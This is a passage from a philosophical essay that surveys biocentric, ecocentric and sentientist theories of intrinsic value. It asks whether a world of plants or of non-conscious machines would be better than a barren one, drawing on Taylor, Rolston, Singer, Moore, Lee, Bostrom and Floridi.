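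Tom Regan, best known for his work on animal rights, explained the disagreement with Feinberg in a 1981 essay in Attfield's collection by distinguishing what a being is interested in from what is in its interest. Only a conscious being can be interested in water, but this leaves open whether water is in an oak's interest. Regan grants that no azalea is happy, but denies that happiness is the only kind of good a thing can have.

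Gary Varner's "Biocentric Individualism" (2002), also in Attfield's collection, supports the second sense of "interest" with cases about people and cats. Many philosophers hold that something is in your interest if you want it, or would want it if you were well enough informed and gave equal weight to every stage of your life. Nineteenth-century British sailors needed about 10 milligrams of ascorbic acid a day to avoid scurvy, but no one then had heard of ascorbic acid. If being well informed means knowing the best science of the day, this view implies that getting it was not in the sailors' interest, which is surely wrong.

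A defender of the theory could define being well informed as knowing everything that science will ever discover. Varner therefore adds the case of his cat, Nanci. She wants to go outside, where she may catch feline leukaemia virus and pick up fleas, to which she is allergic. It makes no sense to ask what Nanci would want if she understood viruses, but staying in is plainly in her interest in some respects. Varner concludes that some interests rest on biological needs, whatever their owner wants or could want. Plants have biological needs too, so they have interests. He identifies these needs from an organism's evolutionary history. This is a version of the etiological account, the theory that the selection history that produced a thing fixes its goals or functions.

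Varner's cases show that a creature can have an interest in something it could never want. They are weaker evidence that a thing with no experiences can have interests, because scurvy hurts and an allergic cat with fleas is miserable. Someone who agrees with Peter Singer that only sentient beings count can explain both cases by the suffering the unmet need would cause.

### Taylor's argument for inherent worth

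Even if a plant has needs, it is a further question whether anyone should care about them. The American philosopher Paul Taylor addressed this in "The Ethics of Respect for Nature" (1981), which is in Attfield's collection as well. Slightly condensed, his argument is:

1. Every organism is a teleological centre of life, meaning a unified system of activities directed towards its own preservation and well-being.
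2. So every organism has a good of its own.
3. A rational and scientifically informed person would accept what Taylor calls the biocentric outlook on nature.
4. On that outlook, respect is the only fitting attitude to take towards wild living things.
5. To respect them in this way is to regard them as having inherent worth.
6. So people should regard every wild organism as having inherent worth.

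Taylor considers the first two steps fairly plain facts of biology. A bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree, and watering the soil helps it, although the tree is aware of neither. An organism's good is the full development of its biological powers, which it achieves to the extent that it is healthy and can cope with its surroundings through the normal life cycle of its species. People can take the tree's standpoint without pretending that it has thoughts, by judging whether events are good, bad or indifferent for it.

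These facts alone do not establish that the tree matters. Taylor points out that we can say a thing has a good of its own but lacks inherent worth without contradicting ourselves. Inherent worth means that all moral agents should take the thing's good into account, and that realizing this good is valuable as an end, for the thing's own sake. Taylor tries to get from having a good to having inherent worth through the biocentric outlook, which has four parts: humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other species; all living things depend on one another; each organism is a teleological centre of life; and humans are not inherently superior to other living things.

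Taylor's argument depends mostly on the fourth part. He objects that people who claim superiority because they can reason are judging by a human standard, since speed is the better capacity from the standpoint of a cheetah's good. He compares people who claim greater worth simply as humans, whatever their merits, to hereditary aristocrats, who outranked others by birth. Once people give up this prejudice, he thinks, they will ascribe the same inherent worth to all living things, since nobody has shown that any species is higher or lower than another. He offers the outlook as a coherent picture that fits the science, though he does not claim to have proved it, and thinks that anyone open to the reality of other organisms' lives would find it acceptable.

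The argument is weakest here, because failing to show that humans are superior to nettles does not show that the two are equal. Someone could also give up human superiority and conclude that all beings with experiences have worth, which includes rats but not nettles. The comparison with aristocracy does not count against that view, because consciousness is not limited to one species. Taylor answers that thinking, even if the word covers all forms of consciousness, is valuable only to creatures that enjoy it or need it, and that many organisms live well by the standards of their species without it. But a sentientist will agree that a nettle can live well by the standards of its species, and ask why anyone should care about those standards.

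### Equal worth and degrees of significance

If every living thing has equal worth, ordinary life is difficult to justify, because nobody can eat, walk or fight off an infection without killing something. Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and theologian who preached "reverence for life" long before Taylor, accepted this consequence. In a passage that Varner quotes, he wrote that he becomes guilty whenever he injures life, even to save a greater number of other lives. Varner observes that, on this view, Schweitzer apparently became guilty by killing microbes in his own hospital.

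Taylor was more lenient. Varner reports that in his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*, Taylor allowed people to override the most basic interests of plants and some animals to survive, and also to pursue culturally important aims not needed for survival, provided that they harm as few living things as possible. The philosopher Gene Spitler had objected that Taylor's outlook would make killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing humans. Taylor's reply, *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983), maintained that people could adopt the outlook and that it was reasonable. Attfield finds Taylor's practical rules defensible but incompatible with the equality of species. This seems correct, because if each stalk of wheat had the same worth as the person who eats it, it would be very hard to explain why people may routinely kill wheat for food.

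Like Goodpaster, Attfield holds that all living things count, but that some count for more rather than equally. He thinks equal interests deserve equal consideration, but a person has many interests that wheat does not. Varner thinks the death of a creature with desires is generally worse than the death of one without, and that the long-term projects around which people organize their lives matter more than passing desires. He weeds his garden without guilt but mows around the occasional wildflower, and he admits this is partly because it is nicer to look at than the grass.

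A graded biocentrism may change very little where human projects are involved, since the needs of plants lose to almost all of them. But a very small value is enough to decide a comparison when nothing else is at stake, as with the mindless living world and the barren one. Neither world contains people whose projects could outweigh the plants.

Varner has a second argument designed for such cases, a variant of Moore's comparison of the beautiful and ugly worlds. Its conclusion is that the flourishing of plants is good even if there are no conscious valuers. He left it out of his 1998 book because he doubted it would persuade anyone not already more or less convinced. Attfield reports that Varner has since acknowledged problems with such thought experiments, though Attfield thinks they can be defended.

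### Leopold's land ethic and Callicott's theory of it

For most biocentrists, the value of a wood comes from the trees, ferns and fungi that live in it. Ecocentrists think this leaves out something important, and they usually begin with the land ethic, which the American forester Aldo Leopold set out in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). Leopold regarded land as a community with many kinds of member, including human beings. He proposed that right acts tend to protect the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of this living community, and that wrong acts tend to do the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he offered no systematic theory in support of the land ethic.

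Callicott has tried to supply one that, in Attfield's summary, combines three sources. He takes from David Hume the idea that ethics expresses human attitudes and feelings, and from Charles Darwin an explanation of how those feelings evolved among creatures that lived in groups. From Leopold he takes the idea that the community includes soils, plants and animals. People who feel loyalty towards the communities they belong to, and who learn from ecology that they belong to this one, can feel the same loyalty towards the land. On this theory the land has value for its own sake because people who understand their place in it will care about it in that way.

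The main objection is that such a theory sacrifices individuals to the whole. Attfield argues that Leopold's principle would be disastrous as the foundation of ethics. Individuals, human or otherwise, would have value only to the extent that they contributed to the biotic community, and exterminating them would often not matter. A promise would bind only if keeping it was good for the ecosystem. In 1980 Callicott came close to accepting this kind of consequence when he held that the human population should fall to around twice that of bears. He later retreated, and in 1989 tried to reconcile the land ethic with concern for individual animals.

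The usual reply to the objection is to treat Leopold's principle as one among several. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much the whole counts when it conflicts with its members. Y. S. Lo finds three successive versions of the land ethic in Callicott's writings, each with more qualifications than the last, and argues that none of them succeeds. Attfield prefers to explain the value of ecosystems by the lives they make possible. He compares an ecosystem to a lifeboat, whose passengers depend on it to stay alive but do not derive their value from its value.

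Darren Domsky raises a different objection, which matters more for worlds without people. If moral standing comes from membership of a shared community, an alien life form with no ties to our community would have no standing. Domsky thinks that people would, or at least could, recognize that such a creature matters morally, so shared community cannot be necessary. Like the alien, the plants on Scherer's imaginary planet Flora have never had anything to do with human beings. The plants of the mindless living world do have a tie to us, because their ancestors lived in the same community as ours. It would be strange, though, if only this shared history made their world better than bare rock, while Flora was no better than Lifeless.

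### Rolston on organisms, species and evolution

Rolston's theory does not depend on community with human beings. In an early paper, Rolston (1975), in *Is There an Ecological Ethic?*, separated two ways in which ecology might bear on ethics, using the advice that people ought to recycle. One argument for the advice goes like this:

- The ecosystem that supports life recycles its materials or perishes.
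- People ought to preserve human life.
- So people ought to recycle.

Here ecology supplies a fact, and a familiar human-centred principle does the moral work. Rolston compares it to the advice to balance a budget, which is sound but does not tell anyone what is worth buying. The other argument starts from the ecosystem:

- An ecosystem with integrity has value.
- So people ought to preserve the integrity of the ecosystem.
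- Recycling preserves it.
- So people ought to recycle.

Rolston reads Leopold as offering the second argument, and only the second applies to the mindless living world, where there is no human life to preserve. Its first premise is an evaluation, which Rolston admits no research could verify. He still thinks people discover beauty and integrity in ecosystems rather than merely imposing them. But he grants that they find unity and harmony there partly because they are disposed to value such things. This is a large concession, since a person without that disposition could study the same ecosystem and find organisms eating one another but no unity or harmony.

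Rolston eventually located value in nature at three levels, the first of which is the individual organism. His 1993 lecture *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value* starts from the one case nobody can doubt, that humans value things, and then looks for value in the rest of nature. He counts every organism as a valuer because it has to distinguish what is good from what is bad for its survival and reproduction. In his view, an organism's genes work as a set of norms that distinguish how things are from how they ought to be for an organism of that kind, and a plant defends its own life as a good without being aware of doing so.

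The second level is the species. Rolston's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is wiping out a rare butterfly to raise the price of specimens that collectors already own. He thinks this would be wrong, and that a species is usually more valuable than any individual specimen because its loss is a loss of genetic possibilities. The third level is the system of natural processes that generates species and individuals. Rolston holds that these processes also deserve respect, and the encyclopedia calls his perspective quasi-religious.

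Rolston holds that the value at all three levels is objective. It does not come from human feeling, as it does for Callicott, and it would exist even if human beings never had. But at the third level, if evolution is valuable because it produces valuable organisms, its value looks instrumental. To claim more for it, one has to find something to respect in a process that also produced the malaria parasite and in which most species have died out. Rolston can answer that the parasite too has a good that it defends, and that new species depend on the disappearance of old ones. The remaining disagreement seems to be about how much of natural history a person is willing to admire.

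### Whether an ecosystem can be better or worse off

Talk of what is good for an ecosystem may also be confused. Feinberg argued that an individual elephant can have interests but the species cannot, because a collection has no beliefs or desires. Biocentrists do not think interests require beliefs or desires, but many of them have a similar doubt about ecosystems. Attfield complains that it is unclear what makes something the same ecosystem over time, let alone what its integrity consists in. If beavers dam a stream and the wood on its banks drowns and becomes a pond, it is hard to say whether an ecosystem has been harmed, has merely changed, or has been replaced by another.

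Taylor proposed in 1981 that a community of organisms does well if it maintains itself from generation to generation as a coherent system and its members are, on average, doing as well as they could under any other workable arrangement. The community's good therefore depends largely on how its members are doing. *Paul Taylor*, a set of lecture notes on his theory, goes further and denies that species and ecosystems have a good of their own. On this view, an ecosystem lacks the kind of genetic programme that specifies an organism's good, and what people call the ecosystem's good is just the average or total good of the organisms in it.

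An ecocentrist can lose this argument without giving up ecocentrism, because something can have intrinsic value even if it can't be better or worse off. Moore's beautiful world and McCloskey's great painting would both be examples. Leopold's integrity, stability and beauty can make the land worth preserving, whether or not they are good *for* the land. The ecocentrist still needs an account of which ecosystems have integrity. Rolston, in *What do we mean by the intrinsic value and integrity*, cautions that "value" and "integrity" may resist precise definition, as "true", "free" and even "alive" do. Imprecise terms are adequate for choosing between a forest and a car park, but they don't help anyone decide whether the beavers have done harm.

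### Two reasons for preferring the mindless living world

Biocentrists prefer the mindless living world to the barren one because it contains organisms whose lives can go well, such as sponges, mosses and bacteria, and the barren one contains none. On this view, the absence of people does not count against the living world. Taylor thought that the community of life, if it could speak, would most likely greet our departure with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'", and that it would probably be better off if humanity disappeared without taking all other life with it.

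Ecocentrists look first at ecosystems. The mindless living world has food webs, many species and an evolutionary history billions of years long, and it may produce forms of life that nobody can predict. Rolston would add the good of each organism, so his theory includes most of what biocentrists care about. Leopold's principle mentions only the community. Callicott's version depends on people who care about that community. Nobody is left in the mindless living world, so the caring has to come from people alive now or people who lived before its last humans died.

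The two approaches lead to different conclusions if we alter the example. Suppose one hardy alga spreads through the seas and over the land until it has replaced every other organism. If each of its countless flourishing cells has the same worth as an oak, and if these worths add up (which Taylor does not assume), the change may have been a great improvement. Varner's ranking would not prevent this result, because neither the oak nor the alga has desires, so both belong at the bottom. Attfield has better grounds to object if he can show that an oak has more interests than a cell. Leopold and Rolston have a straightforward objection, because the living world has lost nearly all its species and most of its complexity.

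An ordinary oak wood raises the opposite difficulty. Most acorns never become trees, and most seedlings die in the shade. Biocentrists who identify an organism's good with the full development of its powers must say that nearly every oak fails to achieve it. On their view, the wood is a wasteful way of producing flourishing oaks, though it is no worse than bare rock unless the failures count against it as heavily as the successes count in its favour. An ecocentrist sees nothing wrong, because surplus acorns feed the rest of the wood and allow natural selection to operate.

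Origins also matter more to ecocentrists than to biocentrists. Taylor limits his ethics to wild living things, but he does not deny that organisms bred and managed for human purposes have a good of their own in the same sense. A biocentrist could therefore value a newly planted wood for its trees. Rolston values an old wood in large part for its connection with the processes that produced it, and a planted copy would have less of this connection, however healthy its trees.

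### What these writers say about machines

This literature mentions machines mostly in passing, often to contrast them with living things. *Intrinsic Value in Nature* reports an argument by the Routleys in which shovels, wrenches and screwdrivers are the standard cases of instrumental value, since nobody would have invented them except to use them. Attfield thinks Goodpaster's argument supports a strong and morally relevant distinction between living creatures and artefacts. Rolston expresses his theory in biological terms, saying that an organism's norms are in its genes, that a species carries genetic possibilities, and that the processes that deserve respect are the ones that generate life.

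Taylor was more hesitant. In the 1981 essay he explicitly left open whether machines have a good of their own, especially those that are "not only goal-directed, but also self-regulating". He was writing about the treatment of wild nature, and said he would apply this idea only there. In a note he referred to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 book *Brainstorms* and advised against settling the question yet. He wrote that once there are machines that function the way human brains do, people may well come to regard them as proper subjects of moral consideration.

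Another set of lecture notes on Taylor's theory, *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, states it more firmly, saying that all organisms, and only organisms, are teleological centres of life with a good of their own. This excludes machines unless some of them count as organisms. The notes titled *Paul Taylor* record an objection from people who tie moral standing to sentience. They argue that cars need oil just as plants need water, and that a heat-seeking missile is goal-directed too, so if plants count, machines must also count, which they think is absurd.

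## Sentientism: no intrinsic value without experience

The objection about cars and missiles comes from sentientists, who believe that only sentient beings are morally considerable. Many of them also believe the stronger claim that nothing has intrinsic value unless somebody has experiences. Only the stronger claim rules out value in a machine world, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Two claims about experience

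Sentientists usually begin with the claim that only a being with experiences can be better or worse off, so only such a being can be harmed or benefited. If this welfare claim is true, an oak has no interests to take into account.

Sentientism about value is the claim that nothing is good in itself unless someone experiences something. Sidgwick gave a classic statement of it in *Methods of Ethics*. Leaving aside the qualities of human beings, he considered the lasting results that people commonly judge to be good and found none that seemed good without some relation to human existence, or at least "to some consciousness or feeling".

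A person can accept the welfare claim and still value a forest that nobody will ever see. She can believe, as McCloskey did about the great painting, that burning it would harm no one but would destroy something good. Lee (2025) defends the welfare claim in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, but says that someone who accepts it can consistently hold that plants are intrinsically valuable and that destroying intrinsically valuable things is bad, other things being equal. Lee suspects that many philosophers who care about plants need nothing more than this.

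The value claim does not imply the welfare claim either. Someone could agree with Taylor that drought is bad for an oak, yet deny that this harm makes an unobserved world worse.

Neither claim implies hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good in itself. The philosopher Walter Veit distinguishes strong from moderate sentientism. Strong sentientists think that only the balance of good over bad experiences matters morally. Moderate sentientists think that a being must be conscious to have moral status, but that other things about its life, perhaps its freedom, may matter too.

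### Singer on plants, rivers and missiles

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argues for a sentientist environmental ethics in *The Environment*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*. He considers a plan to dam a remote river, loosely based on the Franklin River in Tasmania. The dam would give a thousand people work for three years and help meet the state's energy needs for a decade. It would also drown many animals and a stand of Huon pines, some of them over a thousand years old. Singer gives great weight to the animals' suffering and to the future lives they would lose, and he thinks the interests of sentient creatures are enough to justify saving most remaining wilderness. He then asks whether the pines, the species and the ecosystem have any value beyond their effects on those creatures.

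Singer doubts it, because we can ask what it is like for a possum to drown, even if we can only answer that it must be horrible, whereas there is nothing it is like to be a tree whose roots are under water. Sunlight and compost are good for plants, so one might still regard a plant's flourishing as good in itself. But Singer thinks that without conscious interests we have no way to decide how much each plant's flourishing counts. Most people would save a two-thousand-year-old pine before a tussock of grass, but he suspects that they are responding to the pine's age, size and beauty. He sees no clear reason why felling an old tree should be worse than smashing a stalactite that took even longer to grow.

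Singer objects mainly that Schweitzer and Taylor use metaphors and then argue as if they were literally true. Plants do not "seek" water or "pursue" their own good, because they are not conscious and cannot intend anything. One might just as well say that a river strives to reach the sea, or that the good of a guided missile is to blow itself up along with its target. All these cases can be explained in purely physical terms. Singer concludes that we have no good reason to respect the physical processes in non-conscious living things more than those in non-living things.

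Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Singer says that it becomes "almost absurd" to calculate whether the lives of wild animals contain more pleasure than pain, and he rightly refuses to infer that those lives count for nothing. A biocentrist can say the same about the pine and the grass. Physical explanation does not separate plants from animals either, since a complete physical explanation of a possum's behaviour may also be possible. Singer's argument therefore depends on the words "in the absence of consciousness", which is where biocentrists disagree. Singer also describes asking what it is like to have an interest frustrated as *one* way of showing that the interest matters morally. A tree fails that test, but there could be other ways to show that its interests matter.

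He concludes, with suitable caution, that the argument from the intrinsic value of plants, species and ecosystems is "at best, problematic", and advises people to rely on the interests of sentient creatures unless someone can put that argument on a firmer footing. This challenges biocentrists and ecocentrists to explain their views, but it does not establish that nothing has intrinsic value without experience.

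The guided missile already brings machines into the dispute, and it is a better comparison to a plant than the river is. A river reaches the sea because water runs downhill, whereas a missile detects that its target has turned and corrects its course, much as a root grows towards moisture. Singer expects his readers to deny that the missile matters, and therefore that the plant does. Readers who are more certain about forests than about missiles can reason in the opposite direction and conclude that if goal-directed behaviour without consciousness is enough to make an oak matter, perhaps it is enough for some machines. A biocentrist could answer that an oak keeps itself going while a missile destroys itself. That is a real difference, but the inhabitants of the machine world keep themselves going too, so she would need another reason to exclude them, such as where their goals came from.

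In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, McKeown also treats plants and machines alike. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Puryear between what matters *for* a thing and what matters *to* it. Harvesting a wheat plant or switching off an old computer may matter for the plant or computer, because it stops them from performing their characteristic functions. But it doesn't matter to them, since neither is a subject of experience. McKeown thinks that only what matters to a being can create obligations towards it. A biocentrist could accept the distinction but reply that she cares about what matters for a plant.

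### Why Moore changed his mind

Singer's arguments are mostly about interests, so they do not refute Moore's claim that the beautiful world is good without being good for anyone. Moore himself abandoned that claim nine years after *Principia Ethica*, in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his 1912 book *Ethics*. He wrote there that it seems "nothing can be an intrinsic good" unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He thought the feeling might have to include some pleasure, and he held that nothing can be intrinsically bad unless it contains some feeling. It follows that the unseen heap of filth is not bad and the unseen mountains are not good, so there is no reason to prefer one world to the other.

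Lamb quotes a firmer statement from Moore's 1942 reply to his critics, in which Moore no longer thought a state of affairs could be good "unless its existence entails the proposition that somebody is having some experience". This version is strict because it requires the good state of affairs itself to include an experience. An unvisited valley could not be good by this standard, even on a crowded planet. The strictness makes no difference for the mindless living world or the machine world, since nobody in either has any experiences.

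It is hard to find an argument behind the change. In 1912 Moore introduced his new view with the words "it does seem as if", in one of two closing remarks he had space for. In the 1942 passage he says that he had changed his mind but gives no reason. This fits his general method, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Moore believed that people know basic truths about what is good by direct insight. In the preface to *Principia Ethica* he called any attempt to argue for them a sign of "confusion". On his own theory, he could only reconsider the question and see whether he got the same answer.

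His principle of organic unities did make the new answer less costly. Moore thought it much better to admire beauty that really exists than to admire something equally beautiful but imaginary. The encyclopedia sets out his explanation with three quantities:

- *a* is the value of the admiration by itself.
- *b* is the value of the beautiful thing's existence by itself.
- *c* is the additional value of the whole in which someone admires a beautiful thing that exists and causes the admiration.

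The total is *a* + *b* + *c*. Since *c* can account for the importance of real beauty, Moore could set *b* at zero without changing his views about art or nature as people experience them. This explains why he no longer needed unseen beauty to have value, but it is not a reason to think that unseen beauty has none.

The same principle allowed Moore to accept the value claim without becoming a hedonist. Sidgwick had argued that a world without pleasure would have no value, and therefore that pleasure is the only ultimate good. Moore replied in 1903 that even if nothing has value without pleasure, other things, such as knowledge or love, could still add to the value of a whole that contains pleasure. In 1912 he used the example of a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery. He thought it almost impossible to believe that this state of mind is as valuable as that of someone who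 fully appreciates *King Lear*, even if the two contain the same amount of pleasure.

Moore's retreat is therefore weak evidence for the value claim, though it weakens the case against it, since the best-known defender of value in an unseen world came to reject that view. The retreat may also be better evidence about beauty than about life. Moore defined the beautiful as whatever it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. If beauty is by definition something for an admirer, it is not very surprising that it should be worthless without one. An oak's health does not depend on anyone's response in this way. Moore's later principle covers oaks as well, but his change of mind began with beauty, which suits the principle unusually well.

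Sprigge (2000) gives the kind of argument that Moore never gave. He holds that intrinsic goodness exists only in being felt as good, so unfelt goodness would be like an unfelt pain. He accepts that "good" then means virtually the same as "pleasure". In 1903 Moore would have replied with his open-question argument that we can sensibly ask whether a torturer's pleasure is good, which we could not do if the two words had the same meaning. Many philosophers now doubt that this test settles what goodness is, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. But even if Sprigge escapes Moore's argument, his premise is already very close to the conclusion that nothing unfelt is good, and someone who values an unseen forest has no reason to grant that premise.

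### Lee's and Kriegel's cases for the welfare claim

Recent defenders of an experience requirement have mostly focused on welfare. According to Lee's theory, being a welfare subject (something that can do well or badly) is the same as having the capacity for consciousness. This does not require the capacity for pleasure or pain. Lee imagines a creature called Zero, whose only possible experiences are of a neutral grey. Zero has a welfare level of zero, as a photon has a charge of zero. A thing that cannot be conscious has no welfare level at all, just as the number three has no charge.

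Lee points out that some questions make sense about conscious creatures but sound wrong about anything else. It sounds wrong, for example, to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living or how desirable it is to be in ChatGPT's position. He also thinks his theory explains why people stop being welfare subjects when they die, even if their bodies remain, since death permanently removes the capacity for consciousness. In an earlier paper, Lee observed that moral questions about simple organisms and sophisticated machines seem to depend on whether they are conscious.

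One objection to sentientism is that plants can flourish. Lee answers that corporations, livers and beehives can flourish too. A liver does well when it is free of toxins, and a corporation when its revenue rises. If we dismiss these as figures of speech, we need to explain why plant flourishing is not one too. A biocentrist might reply that plants are organisms and the others are not. Lee counters that a conscious AI that could feel pain would have welfare without being an organism, and that bacteria are organisms but plausibly have no welfare.

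The conscious AI is a good counterexample to the view that *only* organisms have welfare. The bacteria example is much weaker against biocentrists, many of whom think that bacteria have a good of their own. Lee could then press his demand for a single property that explains why both an oak and a conscious AI have welfare. Having goals is one candidate, but it would imply that corporations have welfare too, and probably also the machines of the machine world.

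The machine world also resembles a case often discussed in philosophy of mind, the "zombie", a creature that behaves and functions exactly like a human being but has no experiences. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, reports the strong intuition that a zombie's life cannot go well or badly for the zombie itself. He considers five explanations of this intuition, as well as the option of rejecting it, and finds that all six have considerable drawbacks. If the intuition is right about a being that laughs, writes letters and appears to grieve exactly as we do, it is presumably right about self-repairing power stations. But the intuition concerns only what is good *for* the zombie, so it leaves open whether a planet of zombies would be better than bare rock.

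### Whether the requirement begs the question

Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that philosophers are not entitled to require consciousness for welfare without a compelling rationale. If consciousness is not important to welfare in some systematic way, insisting on it is what she calls "consciousist". Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* lists experientialism, the theory that only what affects a subject's conscious experience can matter for its welfare, among the available defences of the requirement. But many philosophers reject experientialism. They think, for example, that it is bad for a woman if her husband secretly deceives her, even if she never finds out and her experiences stay exactly the same. Anyone who thinks this accepts that welfare can change without any change in experience, and so needs another reason for denying welfare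 to things that have no experiences.

Lee replies that the two positions are compatible, and compares welfare with weight. An object has mass wherever it is, but it has weight only under a gravitational force. Similarly, a thermostat might in some sense have desires and get what it wants, while only conscious beings benefit from getting what they want. This view is consistent, but that isn't a reason to believe it. Lee says that he prefers to treat his theory as a basic building block in the theory of welfare, since every theory has to start somewhere. A biocentrist starts from the belief that drought is bad for an oak in a sense that matters. An argument that begins by denying this begs the question against her, and she begs the question against Lee if she begins by assuming it.

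Singer's example of the drowning possum also faces an objection. We feel sorry for the possum because we can imagine its terror, but we cannot sympathize with the tree because it has no point of view to imagine. Singer treats this difference as a fact about the tree's interests, but it may only be a fact about sympathy, which is one of several ways of caring. People can care about a dying language or an ancient painting without imagining how things seem to it. If so, a thing's lack of a point of view does not show that it has no value, or even that nobody could care about it for its own sake.

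The sentientist has a good answer to this. People who imagine an unseen forest tend to picture it as a visitor would see it, green and full of light. Moore told his readers to make the unseen world as beautiful as they could imagine, which almost guarantees that they will picture it this way. We may therefore be judging the visit to be good, rather than the forest. This possibility should make us less confident in favourable judgements about the forest, and also in unfavourable judgements about the machines, where people may be reacting to how unpleasant it would be to walk through miles of humming server halls.

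The value claim also depends on a disputed assumption about consciousness. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025) mentions illusionism and eliminativism, on which nothing is conscious in the sense that philosophers usually intend. If either theory is true and moral status requires that kind of consciousness, then nothing has moral status, including humans. Likewise, the value claim would imply that nothing has ever been good. Most people would rather give up the requirement, or restate it in terms of whatever actually happens when someone is in pain.

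### Birch and Sebo on beings that might be sentient

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong focus mainly on recent books about how to treat beings whose sentience is uncertain. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. He adds that people should consider precautions for any "sentience candidate", a system for which the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Birch's candidates include all adult insects, and AI systems with certain features that some leading theories associate with sentience. He considers plants neither candidates nor a priority for investigation. He would have panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate.

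Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* that if a being might matter, we should assume that it does. He thinks AI systems might matter because they are sentient, agents, or both, so he is not strictly a sentientist.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that both authors stop short of what their principles imply. There are roughly 10¹⁹ insects. If each has one millionth of a human being's capacity for good and bad experiences, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, then insects together count for as much as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the human population. Even if the chance that insects are sentient is only 10 percent, a citizens' panel that gave each species seats in proportion to its expected sentience would have about a hundred representatives of insects for every representative of humans. The reviewers do not say whether we should accept this radical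 demotion of humanity or reject the principles that lead to it. They also find it unclear why Birch dismisses theories that attribute sentience to plants as speculative, while giving serious consideration to disputed theories that locate it in the midbrain.

None of this supports the value claim. Birch presents the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering as a minimum that every reasonable ethical view accepts, and the reviewers complain that building on it risks sidelining other values. A principle about suffering does not apply to a world where nobody can suffer, but it does not follow that such a world is worthless.

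In these frameworks, the moral importance of real AI systems depends on the chance that they feel something. The reviewers ask whether Sebo's principles would allow a world in which a moderate number of people work as janitors on a planet covered in server farms, with a 1 percent chance that the servers host a hundred trillion blissfully happy AIs, or an expected one trillion happy lives. If nothing has intrinsic value without experience, the servers have value in themselves only because of that chance, and they would have none in the machine world, where the chance is zero.

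### Bostrom's society with nobody to benefit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a technologically advanced society, with structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but without any being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He compared it to a Disneyland with no children, since there would be economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit".

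Many people find this future bleak, but the comparison to Disneyland may account for some of that reaction. Disneyland exists to entertain visitors, so its rides are pointless without them. The comparison fits an economy that keeps producing goods for consumers who have died out. It fits less well if the machines have ends of their own, because their activity would then have a purpose even without consumers. Bostrom's description also doesn't settle whether consciousness is necessary for value, because he stipulates both that nobody in the society is conscious and that nobody's welfare matters morally. The machine world is stipulated only to lack consciousness, and the welfare claim is partly about whether it follows that nobody's welfare matters there.

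Someone who accepts the value claim can nevertheless give a clear verdict:

1. Nothing is good in itself unless someone experiences something.
2. Nobody in the machine world experiences anything.
3. So nothing in the machine world is good in itself.

The machine world is then no better than the barren one, however intricate its machines and however long they last. The same argument applies to a living world without minds. An Earth covered in moss, ferns and giant redwoods also contains nobody who experiences anything, so a sentientist must conclude that it is no better than bare rock.

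A sentientist might try to exempt the living world by pointing out that animals could evolve there again. That would give the plants value only as a means to the animals' experiences, and the thought experiment rules out such animals because neither world will ever contain anyone who has experiences. If we dropped that condition, we would also have to consider that the machines might one day build something conscious. She could appeal instead to the forest's age or wildness, but if nothing has intrinsic value without experience, neither quality gives the forest such value when nobody is there.

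Some sentientists will accept this result without much discomfort, as Sidgwick would have, and as Moore would have by 1942. Those who find it unacceptable can keep the welfare claim, give up the value claim, and say that the mindless living world is good although nobody in it benefits. But then they cannot dismiss the machine world because nobody benefits there. To dismiss it, they would need to find a difference between redwoods and machines that has nothing to do with experience.

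## Views that find value in non-conscious machines

Some writers think machines can matter without having experiences. One group finds value in order and information wherever they occur. Another holds that beliefs, desires and goals can give something welfare even if it feels nothing. Some people would also welcome AI as humanity's heir, although several of them expect that heir to be conscious.

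### Floridi's information ethics

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi began developing information ethics in the late 1990s as a foundation for computer ethics. He describes everything that exists, including people, rivers and computer files, as an informational entity, which is roughly a structured bundle of data. He holds that each has some minimal worth simply because it exists. He calls what is bad "entropy", meaning any destruction, corruption or impoverishment of informational entities, not the physicist's measure of disorder. Under his principles, people should avoid causing entropy, prevent it, remove it, and help informational entities flourish.

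One of Floridi's examples resembles the last man case on a small scale. A boy in a dumping ground smashes the windscreens of abandoned cars for fun. Nobody will drive the cars again and nobody gets hurt, but many people feel that the boy is doing something wrong. Floridi can explain this directly, because the boy destroys structure for no good reason. As with the last man, though, people may be reacting to the boy rather than to the loss of the windscreens.

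*Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), a survey of theories on which things other than humans have intrinsic value, reports a more general argument by Floridi. He sees no good reason to deny intrinsic value to anything that holds information, and he thinks everything holds some. Each time philosophers have drawn the moral boundary, whether at humans, sentient animals or living things, someone has asked why the things outside it should count for nothing. Floridi asks biocentrists the same question. He presents his theory as a successor to theirs that replaces life with existence and suffering with entropy. The mindless living world therefore has value on his view, but not because it is alive. An oak has value as a highly structured entity, and so does a data centre.

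Critics think this view attributes value to far too many things. If existing is enough, then a spam message, a computer virus and a broken bottle all have some worth of their own. Philip Brey, a Dutch philosopher of technology, objected in 2008 that Floridi had given no convincing argument that everything has even minimal intrinsic value. Brey proposed that many inanimate things deserve respect because of their actual or potential value to persons. His proposal preserves much of Floridi's theory for everyday purposes, but it implies that nothing in the machine world has value unless the machines are persons.

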